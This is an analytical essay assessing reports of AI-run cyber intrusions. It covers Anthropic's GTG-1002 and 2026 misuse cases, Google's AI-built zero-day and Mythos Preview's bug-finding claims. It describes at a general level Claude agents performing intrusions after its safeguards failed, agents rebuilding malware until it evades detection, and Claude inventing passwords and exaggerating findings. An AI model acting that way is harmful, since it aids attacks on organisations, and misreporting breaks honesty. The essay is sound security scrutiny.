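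None of these figures include the work of building the framework, which people did and which Klein called "the hardest part of this entire system." Anthropic hasn't published how long it took. If one programmer spent 160 hours on it, to use a made-up figure, that would be about 5.3 hours for each of 30 targets. At the midpoints of Anthropic's two examples, Claude would spend 6.5 hours on each target and the operators about 18 minutes, so the human share of the total, including the framework, would be about 46%. If the group reused the framework on 300 targets, the human share would fall to about 11%. A skilled team therefore has to do a lot of work at the start, and the share that AI does rises with each new target.

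Klein also thought that the campaign would have taken a team of about ten people without AI. This estimate of uplift is arguably more useful than any percentage, though Anthropic didn't publish the reasoning behind it.

Anthropic's blog post originally claimed that the AI had made "thousands of requests per second". On 14 November, the day after publication, the company corrected this to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second", which matches the full report. The error could have exaggerated the speed about a thousandfold, and it had already spread. Mike Bell, founder of the security company Suzu Labs, repeated the original figure in SC Media's *Anthropic's AI disclosure* and wondered how the group had paid for so much computing.

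The correction also weakens Anthropic's argument in the full report that the tempo "proves" the use of an autonomous model. A person can't type several requests a second, so software must have been sending them. But simple scripts can work at that speed too, and the rate alone doesn't show how many of the choices were Claude's. Anthropic also argued that far more data went into the model than text came out, which suggests that Claude was analysing stolen files. That is better evidence, though only someone with the logs can tell stolen files from scanner output.

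### The missing indicators

The most common complaint was that defenders couldn't use the report. An offensive security specialist who goes by djnn wrote on 16 November that it "smells like bullshit", and The Stack quoted the criticism at length. Anthropic had not included indicators of compromise or mapped the attackers' techniques to MITRE ATT&CK, both of which djnn expected from a threat intelligence report. djnn also asked how an emergency response team was supposed to recognise an AI agent on its network.

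In BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025), the British security researcher Kevin Beaumont agreed with the security writer Jeremy Kirk's criticism of the report and added that Anthropic's previous report had been odd too. Beaumont expected the practical effect on defenders to be about zero because existing products would probably detect open-source tools. He suspected, without offering evidence, that Anthropic had left out the indicators to avoid being criticized for this.

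Beaumont's two points pull against each other to some extent. If defenders can already detect the tools, a list of file hashes wouldn't help them much. A reader of Bruce Schneier's blog made this argument in reply to djnn and asked whether the speed and scale of the attack mattered more. (Schneier's own post is sometimes easy to mistake for an endorsement. Schneier (2025), in *AI as Cyberattacker*, only quoted Anthropic's announcement and added no opinion.)

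But indicators also let outsiders check a report. If Anthropic had published the addresses of the group's servers, a company could have searched its records for them and perhaps confirmed that it was a target. Researchers could have compared the addresses with those of servers that Chinese groups had used before. Without indicators, readers had to trust Anthropic's account of what happened and who was behind it.

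The complaint about techniques is weaker. Anthropic did describe the order of the attack. It also mentioned a backdoor account, the theft of certificates from configuration files, and server-side request forgery, a type of flaw that lets an attacker make a server send requests. But the descriptions were general and didn't name any open-source tools. In August, Anthropic had been more specific about GTG-2002. It named a tool whose code the criminal had disguised, the antivirus product the disguise was meant to fool, and the Microsoft programs that the malware imitated. Anthropic didn't explain why it had stopped publishing that kind of detail.

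Klein responded to the complaint about indicators by telling CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared them privately with technology firms, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements, but didn't want to make them public. Anthropic had done the same in August. Private sharing may protect many people, since large technology firms can use the indicators to defend their customers, but it doesn't help independent researchers who want to check the claim or companies that didn't receive them. BleepingComputer asked Anthropic for technical information and got no answer.

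Bell pointed out in SC Media that Anthropic may have withheld details because victims needed to finish their own investigations first, or because it was working with law enforcement or making sure the attack was over. These are good reasons not to name victims or describe their networks. They are less convincing reasons to withhold the addresses of the attackers' own servers, which wouldn't normally identify a victim. Publishing those addresses tells attackers which servers to abandon, but security companies face the same problem whenever they publish indicators.

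Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic with disclosing the attack but wanted to see prompts, code samples and failures, CyberScoop reported. Readers still couldn't tell which tasks AI had sped up and which ones standard tools would have done anyway. Her request addresses the disputed claim more directly than the request for indicators does, because a server address can show that an attack took place but not whether a person or a model was running it. Anthropic would have had to remove anything that helped other attackers copy the method, and that might have been most of the interesting material.

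### Volexity's report on UTA0388

On 8 October 2025 the security company Volexity published a report on UTA0388, another China-aligned group that it believed was using language models. The Stack contrasted this report with Anthropic's because Volexity had included both indicators and techniques, as critics wanted. Defenders could get the findings quickly. OffSeq's *APT Meets GPT* (2025) shows that AlienVault OTX, a public exchange for threat data, had an entry for the report on the day of publication.

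UTA0388 specialized in phishing. From June to August it emailed organizations in North America, Asia and Europe, posing as senior researchers at institutions that didn't exist. Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Aligned UTA0388 Uses AI Tools in Global Phishing Campaigns* says the group then began holding long conversations with its targets before sending them a malicious file. Volexity named the malware GOVERSHELL.

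Volexity couldn't see the group's conversations with a chatbot, so it inferred that a language model was involved. No single clue was enough, but Volexity was highly confident based on the combination of the campaigns' pace, their variety and some "nonsensical decisions".

OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) reports that the company banned ChatGPT accounts whose activity overlapped with UTA0388 and a second group. At least one account was reportedly registered with an email address that had also been used to send phishing messages. Some of the code that the users worked on resembled GOVERSHELL. OpenAI's evidence from the prompts therefore matched Volexity's evidence from the attacks. In the case of GTG-1002, no victim or security company that saw the attack arrive has publicly provided matching evidence.

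The comparison has limits. OpenAI shared its indicators with industry partners too, so the public ones came from the security company. OpenAI also claimed much less. It found that the users mainly wanted to do familiar work faster, such as writing emails and fixing code, and that its model gave them no new offensive abilities, so nobody had to prove that AI was running the operation. And a security company that has watched an attack arrive can publish what it saw, while a developer mostly sees the attacker's side. Anthropic could have asked a victim or an outside company to publish alongside it, or explained why none would.

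### Few successes and familiar tools

Most of the attacks failed, which raises doubts about how capable Claude was. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) asks what good it does to remove people from the work if so few attempts succeed, and whether a more traditional campaign would have done better. Bell put the success rate at roughly 10–17%, or three to five of the 30 targets. He thought this could mean that the defences had worked or that the AI approach had serious limits.

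This rate may not be low. Nobody offered a figure for how often skilled human spies break into large technology companies and government agencies, and Anthropic counted only the intrusions it could confirm. The attempts may also have taken little of the operators' time. If Anthropic's two examples are typical, the operators spent between 7 and 30 minutes per target reviewing Claude's work, or at most 15 hours for all 30. With three to five successes, that is between about 40 minutes and 5 hours of review per success. The total time was higher, since this excludes work on the framework and any extra checking, but a group that can try many targets with little effort may accept failing at most of them.

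Without a human baseline, critics can't show that people would have done better, and Anthropic can't show that they would have done worse or taken longer. Klein's estimate of ten people is the only public attempt at a comparison.

Beaumont objected that the attackers "aren't inventing something new". Anthropic agreed about the tools, and its report stresses how common they were. The disagreement is over whether combining them automatically is an important change. According to Ars Technica, many researchers compared the advance to Metasploit, a toolkit that has for decades packaged exploits for easy use. Metasploit is useful, but in their view it didn't make hackers much more capable or their attacks more severe.

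The comparison with Metasploit is only partly right. Metasploit runs the exploit that a person selects, while GTG-1002's agents read the results of one tool and chose what to try next, which used to take up a skilled person's time. The idea wasn't new, though. CyberScoop noted that researchers at New York University had already built a similar framework in 2025 that automated large parts of a ransomware attack. But this seems to have been the first time a state group used one successfully against real targets.

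Anthropic also wrote that groups with less experience and fewer resources could now potentially carry out attacks of this kind. The GTG-1002 case isn't much evidence for this, because Anthropic described the group as well-resourced and professionally coordinated, and the group built the framework, which Klein said was the hard part. The August case, with one criminal and at least 17 possible victims, is better evidence.

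Daniel Card, a British security professional, argued in The Stack that many organizations fail to enforce decent passwords or install known fixes, and that attackers already do them serious damage with simple scripts. For those organizations, he argued, a new kind of attacker barely changes what they should do first. His argument is about priorities and would hold even if Anthropic's report were entirely true.

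### Why would attackers do so well with Claude?

Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, refused to believe that attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could. He asked Ars Technica why these attackers got what they wanted from the models 90% of the time while everyone else got "ass-kissing, stonewalling, and acid trips". Many practitioners evidently recognised the experience. Ars Technica added that researchers and legitimate software developers were still reporting only modest gains from AI.

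The 80–90% figure was Anthropic's estimate of how much of the work AI did. Tentler asks about it as if it were a success rate, but a model can do 90% of the work and do a lot of it badly. Anthropic reported plenty of failures, including invented passwords and no confirmed break-in at a majority of targets. The attackers also had something like Tentler's "acid trips", and they built checks to deal with them.

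Other people were also getting good results. XBOW's agent had been finding real flaws in live websites since before the campaign, while the tester strayvoltage got almost nothing from GPT-5 in a different scaffold. A team that spends weeks building a framework for one purpose can expect more from a model than someone who asks it for help at a command line. Tentler was still right to be suspicious, because Anthropic published neither the framework nor any sessions, so readers couldn't tell how much the framework had improved the results.

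Others wondered why Chinese spies would choose Claude. The security researcher known as the Grugq asked why, if China was doing so well in AI, its hackers had to use Anthropic's model. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that a state group that wanted to stay hidden would probably build something in-house, because American AI companies watch for misuse. She concluded that the group had wanted to be seen, perhaps to send Washington a message.

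A simpler explanation is that Claude was good at the job and the group accepted the risk. The users that OpenAI banned also appeared to be working for Chinese intelligence, and they used ChatGPT while looking into further automation with the Chinese model DeepSeek. Chinese operators evidently do use American models, so the choice of Claude isn't a strong argument against Anthropic's account.

### Marketing and regulatory capture

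Card called the announcement "marketing guff", though in the same post he described AI as a "super boost". Kostas T, a security consultant, rated it "90% Flex 10% Value" in The Stack. A reader could easily take part of the announcement as a sales pitch to security teams. After describing the attack, Anthropic asked why anyone should keep releasing such models, and answered that the same abilities make Claude crucial for defence. It added that its own investigators had used Claude extensively on the case.

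The report is an awkward advertisement, however, because Anthropic was admitting that spies had used its product to break into important organizations and that its safeguards had not stopped them at first. Anthropic also disclosed that Claude made things up, which a company that only wanted to impress customers could have left out. Still, the repeated superlatives and the mistaken request rate suggest that Anthropic was keen to make the case sound historic, and they are good reasons to read its summary sceptically.

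After US senator Chris Murphy reacted to the report with alarm, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning companies bending regulation to serve their own interests. LeCun accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to frighten people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence, which would remove some of Anthropic's competitors.

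The report recommends that security teams try AI for defence, that companies share threat information, and that AI developers invest in safeguards. It doesn't argue against open models, and the model used in the campaign was a closed one, which Anthropic could monitor and cut off. Someone else could use the case to argue against open models, since nobody can ban an account on a model that runs on the attacker's own computer. LeCun's employer also had an interest in the matter, having released many models for anyone to download. His accusation may be right about Anthropic's wider aims, but it gives no reason to think that the intrusions didn't happen.

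Some experts were less certain either way. Arash Shaghaghi, who teaches cybersecurity at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age (*World's first large-scale cyberattack executed by AI*) that AI hacking had not reached an inflection point but that "the ground is shifting fast". Bell thought the scenario was plausible and that organizations should prepare for such attacks whether or not this one happened exactly as described. That is sensible advice for a security team, but because it doesn't depend on the report being accurate, it makes it easy to stop asking whether the report is accurate.

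### The hearing in Congress and MITRE's entry

Congress largely turned to how to respond. On 17 December 2025, two House subcommittees held a joint hearing on AI, quantum computing and cloud security, where Logan Graham, head of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, testified. According to IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing*, members concentrated on Anthropic's report. The witness list in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026) also includes people from Google, Quantum XChange and Seven Hill Ventures. The hearing could do little to confirm Anthropic's account because no witness on the list represented a victim or a government agency that had investigated the campaign.

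The testimony helped to establish the account as fact. In *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, written for SANS, Rob T. Lee told readers that the witnesses had testified about "something that actually happened". He wrote that there were about 30 American targets, although Anthropic had described the targets as global. His article also shows that practitioners didn't all side with the sceptics.

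MITRE later added the campaign to ATT&CK as entry C0062, which lists more than twenty techniques that GTG-1002 used, such as vulnerability scanning, the use of stolen accounts and the creation of a local backdoor account. This supplies some of what djnn had asked for, because defenders can now compare the campaign with others in a standard vocabulary. Anthropic later similarly assessed the techniques behind 832 banned accounts and concluded that ATT&CK doesn't fully capture what makes attackers with AI dangerous.

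MITRE's entry on the campaign, C0062, is not independent evidence. Its techniques cite a single reference, and their descriptions closely follow Anthropic's report, including the type of flaw and the file format of Claude's notes. The entry lists no server addresses, file hashes or victims. MITRE calls the group a "likely China nexus" actor, which is more cautious than Anthropic's "high confidence", but gives no separate grounds for its assessment.

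In one place, MITRE's entry goes beyond what Anthropic published. It lists the group's servers under a technique for compromised infrastructure, which normally means machines an attacker has taken over from someone else. Anthropic mentioned only "dedicated penetration testing systems" and did not say who owned them.

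## Later reports of intrusions run with AI, 2026

On 10 September 2026, ten months after its report on GTG-1002, Anthropic published a much fuller set of cases in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*. The report covers misuse of Claude that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, propaganda and fraud. The hackers used the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its more capable Mythos and Fable models. The hackers were all outsiders, so the report does not cover the intrusions by developers' own test agents that summer.

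In November 2025 Kevin Beaumont had objected to a "complete lack of IoCs", as BleepingComputer reported. This time Anthropic published indicators of compromise (IoCs), including addresses that attackers connected from and domains they controlled. It also named malware and linked some of the attackers to groups that other companies already tracked. Readers could compare Anthropic's account of one espionage operation, by a group it calls GTG-20006, with a report Microsoft (2026) had published in July.

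| What critics wanted | GTG-1002 (November 2025) | GTG-20006 (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Indicators of compromise | Shared privately | Published |
| Names of malware or tools | None | Seven |
| Link to a known group | None named | Midnight Blizzard |
| Matching account from outside | None | Microsoft's, for part of the operation |
| AI's share of the work | 80–90%, without a formula | No figure |
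| Full session logs | None | None |

Anthropic also explained that it judges uplift by speed, scale and depth. It listed the "skills" (saved instructions for Claude) that attackers had written, which meets a small part of Jen Easterly's earlier request for prompts.

### GTG-20006 and the hotel Wi-Fi attacks

GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. They included ministries, embassies, intelligence bodies and drone companies. In November Anthropic had confirmed only "a handful" of intrusions without saying what the spies took. Here it was much more specific:

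- The group copied mailboxes from at least two makers of drone parts.
- It stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the system was built, which revealed details of an unannounced product.
- It took email records from at least eight organizations, including a national prosecutor's office.
- It broke into a North African government's technology authority and took over 300,000 identity records, as well as registry data on half a million companies or more.

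Anthropic wrote that the group used AI at every stage, from choosing whom to phish to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. The most worrying part for defenders was a loop in which AI agents checked whether security products detected the group's malware and, if one did, altered and rebuilt it until it was no longer detected. Defenders have traditionally made more work for attackers by learning to detect their tools, which forces the attackers to build new ones.

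Anthropic concluded that AI "has inverted the cost back onto defenders", though it added that attackers could outpace new detections "at least in theory". The argument is plausible, but Anthropic gave no figures for how often the loop worked or how long a rebuild took. It also mentioned no mistakes by Claude in this case. In November it had reported that Claude invented passwords and exaggerated its findings, and readers can't tell whether newer models stopped doing this or Anthropic stopped reporting it.

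Microsoft described part of the operation from the victims' side. It called the campaign CaptiveCrunch and the attackers Storm-2945. It considers Storm-2945 a branch of Midnight Blizzard, which the US and UK governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. The attackers tampered with Wi-Fi networks at hotels and similar venues to route guests' traffic through their servers. Some guests then saw fake software updates that installed malware, and others saw pages designed to give the attackers access to their Microsoft accounts. Microsoft published four domains, six network addresses and two file hashes, with the date it first saw each, and searches that defenders could run on their own records.

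Anthropic wrote that this was how GTG-20006 delivered its malware, and the details fit. Anthropic's list of malware names includes CloudSyncSvc. The main malware Microsoft found posed as a "Cloud Sync Service", and its operators managed it from a panel labelled "CloudSync Console". Both companies describe tools that steal passwords from browsers and stop the victim's antivirus software from updating.

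Microsoft was still investigating how the attackers got into the hotel networks, but it suspected a shared service because many of the affected venues had similar equipment. Anthropic also reported that the group had compromised at least three companies that run Wi-Fi for hotels, which supports that suspicion.

This is good evidence that the operation happened, but much weaker evidence of what AI did. Microsoft wrote that the attackers used AI "to support a significant portion of these operations", but AI could support most of a group's operations while doing only a little of the work in each. The only technical clue Microsoft described was a password-stealing script whose consistent style and thorough comments suggested that its author "might have leveraged AI-assisted code generation". Microsoft also thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for their help with the investigation, so its statement about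 AI may rest partly on what they told it. Outsiders still depend on Anthropic's reading of its own logs for the claim that Claude ran much of the campaign.

The attribution is less settled than the two reports make it look. Before Microsoft wrote about the attacks, ThaiCERT's *Attack via Hotel Wi-Fi Targets Microsoft 365 Account Credentials* (2026), an alert from Thailand's computer emergency team, had already placed them in several US cities, India and Saudi Arabia. According to CPO Magazine, the security company ReliaQuest had linked a similar campaign to APT28, a different Russian group that belongs to military intelligence. Microsoft thinks the two groups use similar methods but work separately. Anthropic wrote only that its attribution was "consistent with public reporting" on Midnight Blizzard, and that one operator spoke Russian and chose targets that would interest the Russian state.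 Since Anthropic relied on other people's attribution, its report shouldn't count as a second, independent attribution to the SVR.

### GTG-50014 and the problem of measuring uplift

GTG-50014 is Anthropic's name for several people it suspects of being affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays. One French-speaking operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and had software search them for passwords and keys that programmers had left inside by mistake. Most of that operator's confirmed breaches began with working keys from this search or a similar search of email addresses on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

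The affiliates took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and posted it on a public website to pressure the company to pay. At an airline, they reached systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. They also claimed that they could control car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers, but their own word is the only evidence for this.

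In one case they broke into a software provider and used that access to take data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They then copied more than 2,100 sets of access tokens, which keep users logged in, from over 40 companies in about 34 hours. Anthropic wrote that "AI agents performed nearly all of the work". As with the 80–90% figure in November, it didn't explain how it had worked this out.

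Anthropic's three measures of uplift are a sensible start, but they are hard to apply without knowing what the same people could have done without AI. On speed, for example, copying 2,100 sets of tokens in 34 hours comes to about one a minute, which an ordinary script could manage. In another case, an affiliate went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours, but some ransomware attacks already took less than an hour. Cynthia Kaiser, the former FBI official, told the Reuters reporter AJ Vicens in May that most threats still didn't rely on AI at all.

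The number of victims also doesn't show that AI made a difference. All 200 customers were victims of a single breach, and a breach of a company that stores other companies' data would affect many customers with or without AI.

Depth is the most convincing of the three. Anthropic wrote that the operators often didn't understand the systems they had broken into. They gave Claude a general goal and let it study the system, write the necessary scripts and keep going until it finished. In the past, someone would have needed to learn each unfamiliar system, and this may be where AI saved the affiliates the most time. Still, ShinyHunters was carrying out large thefts before this, and Anthropic didn't compare the group's earlier attacks with its newer ones, though it could have.

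### Do attackers still need skill?

Anthropic concluded from its cases that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers." CyberScoop ran a version of this claim as its headline, *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*. But the Russian spies and experienced extortionists in the report are not good examples of unskilled attackers. Another group in the report, which included two Chinese undergraduates, produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. But one of the students had interned at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another.

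The best example is a lone French-speaking hacktivist who targeted European political parties, media and think tanks. This person got into at least 14 of 42 targets, or one in three, compared with at most about one in six for GTG-1002. The targets were probably easier than the technology companies and government agencies that GTG-1002 attacked, and Anthropic didn't say how capable the hacktivist was without Claude. The amateur's complete logs, which OALABS published in June, are better evidence on this point because readers can see the person's limitations in them.

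*Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS before Anthropic's September report, argued that autonomous AI attacks were still "largely aspirational". It described a breach of nine Mexican government agencies as more typical. In that breach, one capable person used Claude Code and ChatGPT to work much faster but directed every stage. CSIS expected mid-level attackers to gain the most from AI, because they know enough to spot a model's mistakes but lack the staff to work at scale.

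If Anthropic's description of the 34-hour theft is right, "aspirational" no longer describes at least some parts of an attack. But Anthropic agreed with much of the sceptics' case. It wrote that none of the operations depended on an entirely new technique, that people still chose the targets and decided how to make money, and that a person directed every step of the operations behind several of the worst breaches.

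### Google's zero-day case, May 2026

Anthropic could see the attackers' prompts but little of what happened on the victims' networks. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, published on 11 May 2026, by contrast, described a criminal group's exploit for a previously unknown flaw, but Google had no record of how the group made it. Google believed this was the first time it had caught an attacker with a zero-day exploit developed with AI, and that the group had planned to use it on many victims.

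The flaw was in a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems, which Google didn't name. It let an attacker who already had a valid username and password skip the second login check required by two-factor authentication. The developer had written an exception into the program that made it trust some requests it shouldn't have.

Google had "high confidence" that an AI model had helped the criminals find the flaw and write the exploit. It didn't think the model was its own Gemini. Its evidence came from the script, which had a textbook layout, many explanatory notes and an invented severity score for the flaw. People who write exploits for their own use rarely explain the code in such detail, and making up a score is a typical mistake for a language model.

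These clues are good evidence that a model wrote the script, but they don't show that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and then asked a chatbot to write the code. Google argued separately for a model's role in finding the flaw, on the grounds that ordinary scanning tools look for crashes and unsafe inputs and tend to miss errors of logic, while language models are good at detecting when a program's exceptions contradict its purpose. That makes it plausible that a model found the flaw, but human researchers find errors of logic too.

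SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) called the exploit the first confirmed case of its kind, although Google had inferred AI's role from the code. SiliconANGLE also reported that errors in the criminals' implementation had probably interfered with the exploit's use. Google's summary suggested that its discovery of the exploit may have prevented the attack. Both could be true, but the errors make the criminals look less capable. According to Vicens, the announcement added to the worry about AI hacking that spring.

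By September Google was describing the use of AI in live attacks. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reported a case in which attackers with an AI coding chatbot went from breaking into a cloud system to harvesting passwords and keys on a large scale in under six hours. Anthropic, a competitor of Google, reported a similar pace for the ShinyHunters affiliates.

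### How practitioners received the September report

Practitioners had been divided over such reports for some time. *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity’s Cynicism Problem*, a commentary by the research and advisory firm Forrester, describes how some people in the security community tried to learn from AI developers' accounts of misuse while others dismissed them as marketing noise. Forrester thought the cynicism was understandable because security companies rarely disclose their own breaches unless they have to.

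The September report was better received than its predecessor. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, wrote that security experts had largely applauded it, and that it had more detailed analysis than OpenAI's similar reports and included indicators that security teams could use. The only expert Martin quoted was David Agranovich, who founded Meta's team for disrupting such operations and now works at Google. His background may make him more sympathetic than most. He worried that headlines would blame Claude without mentioning that the public knew about the attacks only because Anthropic had investigated them. "If we don't incentivize (or require) companies to share this stuff, they'll stop," he wrote.

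Martin still pointed out that Anthropic gave no overall figures for how much misuse it detects. WDBO, an American news station, noted that Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn and that one of its researchers had announced his resignation over safety two days before the report. A company in that position has obvious reasons both to look vigilant and to avoid telling investors that Russian spies use its product. Motive matters less than it did in November, because other companies can use the published indicators to check at least some of the claims.

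### What criminals were saying on their own forums

By contrast, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, studied how people on online crime forums had taken up AI tools and found a lot of interest but little disruption. They used CrimeBB, a collection of more than 100 million posts and chat messages from the cybercrime underground, spanning more than 15 years.

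Hughes and colleagues found that unskilled users gained little from AI coding tools because they could already download ready-made scripts. Skilled users benefited more, but mainly by using chatbots to check errors and look up code, as ordinary programmers do. AI made the most difference in businesses that criminals had already automated, such as networks of fake social media accounts, manipulation of search results and some romance scams. The researchers also found signs that the safeguards on commercial models were working. They thought people had exaggerated the role of "dark AI", chatbots advertised as free of safeguards. One reason was that newcomers learn hacking from other people and value the company as much as the knowledge.

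Ben Collier, one of the three researchers, presented the findings at a London conference on security and technology. According to Computer Weekly's *Cyber experts take an optimistic view of AI-powered hacking*, he said that most forum members who tried the tools lacked the basic technical skills to use them effectively for crime. He added that most of the coding in cybercrime is the routine work of running a small business rather than hacking, and that Claude will help with it without users having to bypass its safeguards.

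The study and Anthropic's report could both be right, because they cover different people and mostly different periods. The study runs from ChatGPT's release in 2022 to the end of 2025, so it overlaps with the period in Anthropic's September report by only about a month and can't show what criminals do with newer models. By design, it also excludes state groups and serious organised crime, which rules out GTG-20006 and possibly some of the people behind the largest thefts. Forum posts also show only what people choose to discuss, and someone who has found a profitable use for AI has good reason to keep quiet about it.

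The study is still a useful check on Anthropic's claim about skill. If AI had made attackers' skill irrelevant by the end of 2025, some of the thousands of unskilled people on these forums should have noticed.

### Which cases developers see and choose to publish

Anthropic wrote that its cases were the most notable and novel ones it had found and "aren't typical misuse". That is a reasonable way to choose what to warn people about, but readers can't use such cases to estimate how common these attacks are or how fast they are spreading.

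Suppose that one in 200 people who misuse a model for hacking runs a large campaign. A company that investigates 400 accounts will find about two such campaigns, and a company that investigates 1,600 will find about eight. The second company's report will look more alarming even if attackers are behaving the same way. To tell whether large campaigns had become more common, readers would need the total number of accounts investigated, which is the kind of figure that Martin found missing.

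A broader sample from Anthropic looks less dramatic. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these accounts, 560 had used Claude to develop malware, but only 54 (6.5%) had used it to move through a victim's network, as the attackers in the most striking cases did. The sample isn't random, because Guru and colleagues chose accounts with enough detail to classify. They found that the share of accounts at medium risk or above, on Anthropic's own scale, rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second, and acknowledged that better detection may explain part of the rise.

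Selection can also distort the relationship between skill and danger. Guru and colleagues found only a weak correlation, 0.28, between an attacker's technical skill and the rest of the risk score, which seems to support the idea that skill no longer matters much. But if Anthropic tends to notice an account either because the attacker is skilled or because Claude is contributing a lot, unskilled people who get little help from Claude will mostly be missing from the sample, and the unskilled people who remain will look unusually dangerous. The forums that Hughes and colleagues studied may be full of unskilled people who get little help.

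Developers also miss some attackers. Anthropic can't see what people do with another company's model or with one that runs on their own computers. Stolen access makes attackers harder to detect, because their activity appears under a real customer's name. The French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys to AI services, and some ShinyHunters affiliates switched to their victims' keys as soon as they found them. Anthropic detected these people, but nobody knows how many others using stolen keys it has missed.

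## The announcement of Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it had decided not to release to the public. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company claimed that the model had found thousands of serious flaws in a few weeks, including at least one in every major operating system and web browser. It also said that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws.

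Anthropic published two longer documents the same day. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests and a few of the bugs. The *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company was holding the model back largely because of its hacking skills. A footnote adds that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling dangerous abilities, did not require this. The decision was the company's own judgement, so outsiders had no published threshold to check it against.

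Anthropic gave selected organizations access through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws before attackers have similar models. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software could use the model too. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million of output. In June Anthropic expanded the programme to about 200 partners (Tolomia, 2026, *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*). In October it announced that Glasswing members would move into the top tier of a wider scheme for vetted security professionals.

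Anthropic also withheld most of the evidence. According to Carlini and colleagues, maintainers had yet to fix over 99% of the flaws, and describing them would have helped attackers. For some of these flaws and exploits, the post gives a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file. Nobody can work out the file from its hash, and Anthropic can't later substitute a different file with the same hash. The hashes therefore prove that Anthropic had certain files in April, but not that the files contained anything important. Carlini and colleagues admitted that, for all a reader could tell, the files "could be empty".

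### How the model looked for bugs

Anthropic's researchers used a simple scaffold. They put a program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet and asked the model to rank each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting bugs. They then started many copies of the model, each on a different file, with a prompt that amounted to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program." Each copy read the code, ran the program to test suspected bugs, and either submitted a bug report with a demonstration or reported finding nothing. Another copy read the reports and discarded trivial ones.

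The researchers concentrated on memory errors partly because running the program makes false positives much rarer for them. A tool called Address Sanitizer detects when a program touches memory it shouldn't, so the model can't easily invent such a flaw. Carlini and colleagues wrote that they had not yet encountered a false positive among the memory bugs in FFmpeg, a widely used video library. They conceded that logic errors, such as a login page that lets the wrong person in, have no equivalent check.

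The best public evidence of a jump in ability was a comparison with older Anthropic models under the same conditions. Anthropic ran each model once on about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash from 1 (a basic crash) to 5 (complete control over what the program does next). Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each produced a few hundred crashes at levels 1 and 2 and one at level 3. Mythos Preview produced 595 at levels 1 and 2, a handful at levels 3 and 4, and ten at level 5. A bigger search budget can't explain this difference if each model had the same number of attempts, though Anthropic ran and graded the test itself.

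### How many of the "thousands" had people checked?

The announcement presented the thousands of high-severity flaws as a finding, but Carlini and colleagues wrote in their technical post that Anthropic was "unable to state with certainty" that the flaws were as serious as the model had rated them. Human reviewers hired by Anthropic had checked 198 reports by then. They agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them and came within one level in 98%. Anthropic extrapolated from these figures to more than a thousand critical flaws and thousands of high-severity ones.

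If Carlini and colleagues chose the 198 reports at random, sampling error would put the true rate of agreement at roughly 85 to 93%. But they didn't explain how they chose them, and Anthropic was sending the most severe reports to reviewers first. The 89% also measures agreement about severity, not how many of the thousands of findings were real, which is what Schneier and Lie had asked about.

Anthropic answered that question six weeks later, in a 22 May update to *Project Glasswing*. It reported that the model had found 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects and had rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, had assessed 1,752 of those. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real and 1,094 (62.4%) to be both real and of high or critical severity.

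Reviewers agreed with the model's severity ratings much less often than in April, when the two matched exactly 89% of the time. They later moved 31% of the real flaws below "high", but at the April rate they could have downgraded at most 11%. The April sample was evidently not representative of the rest, perhaps because reviewers saw the clearest cases first.

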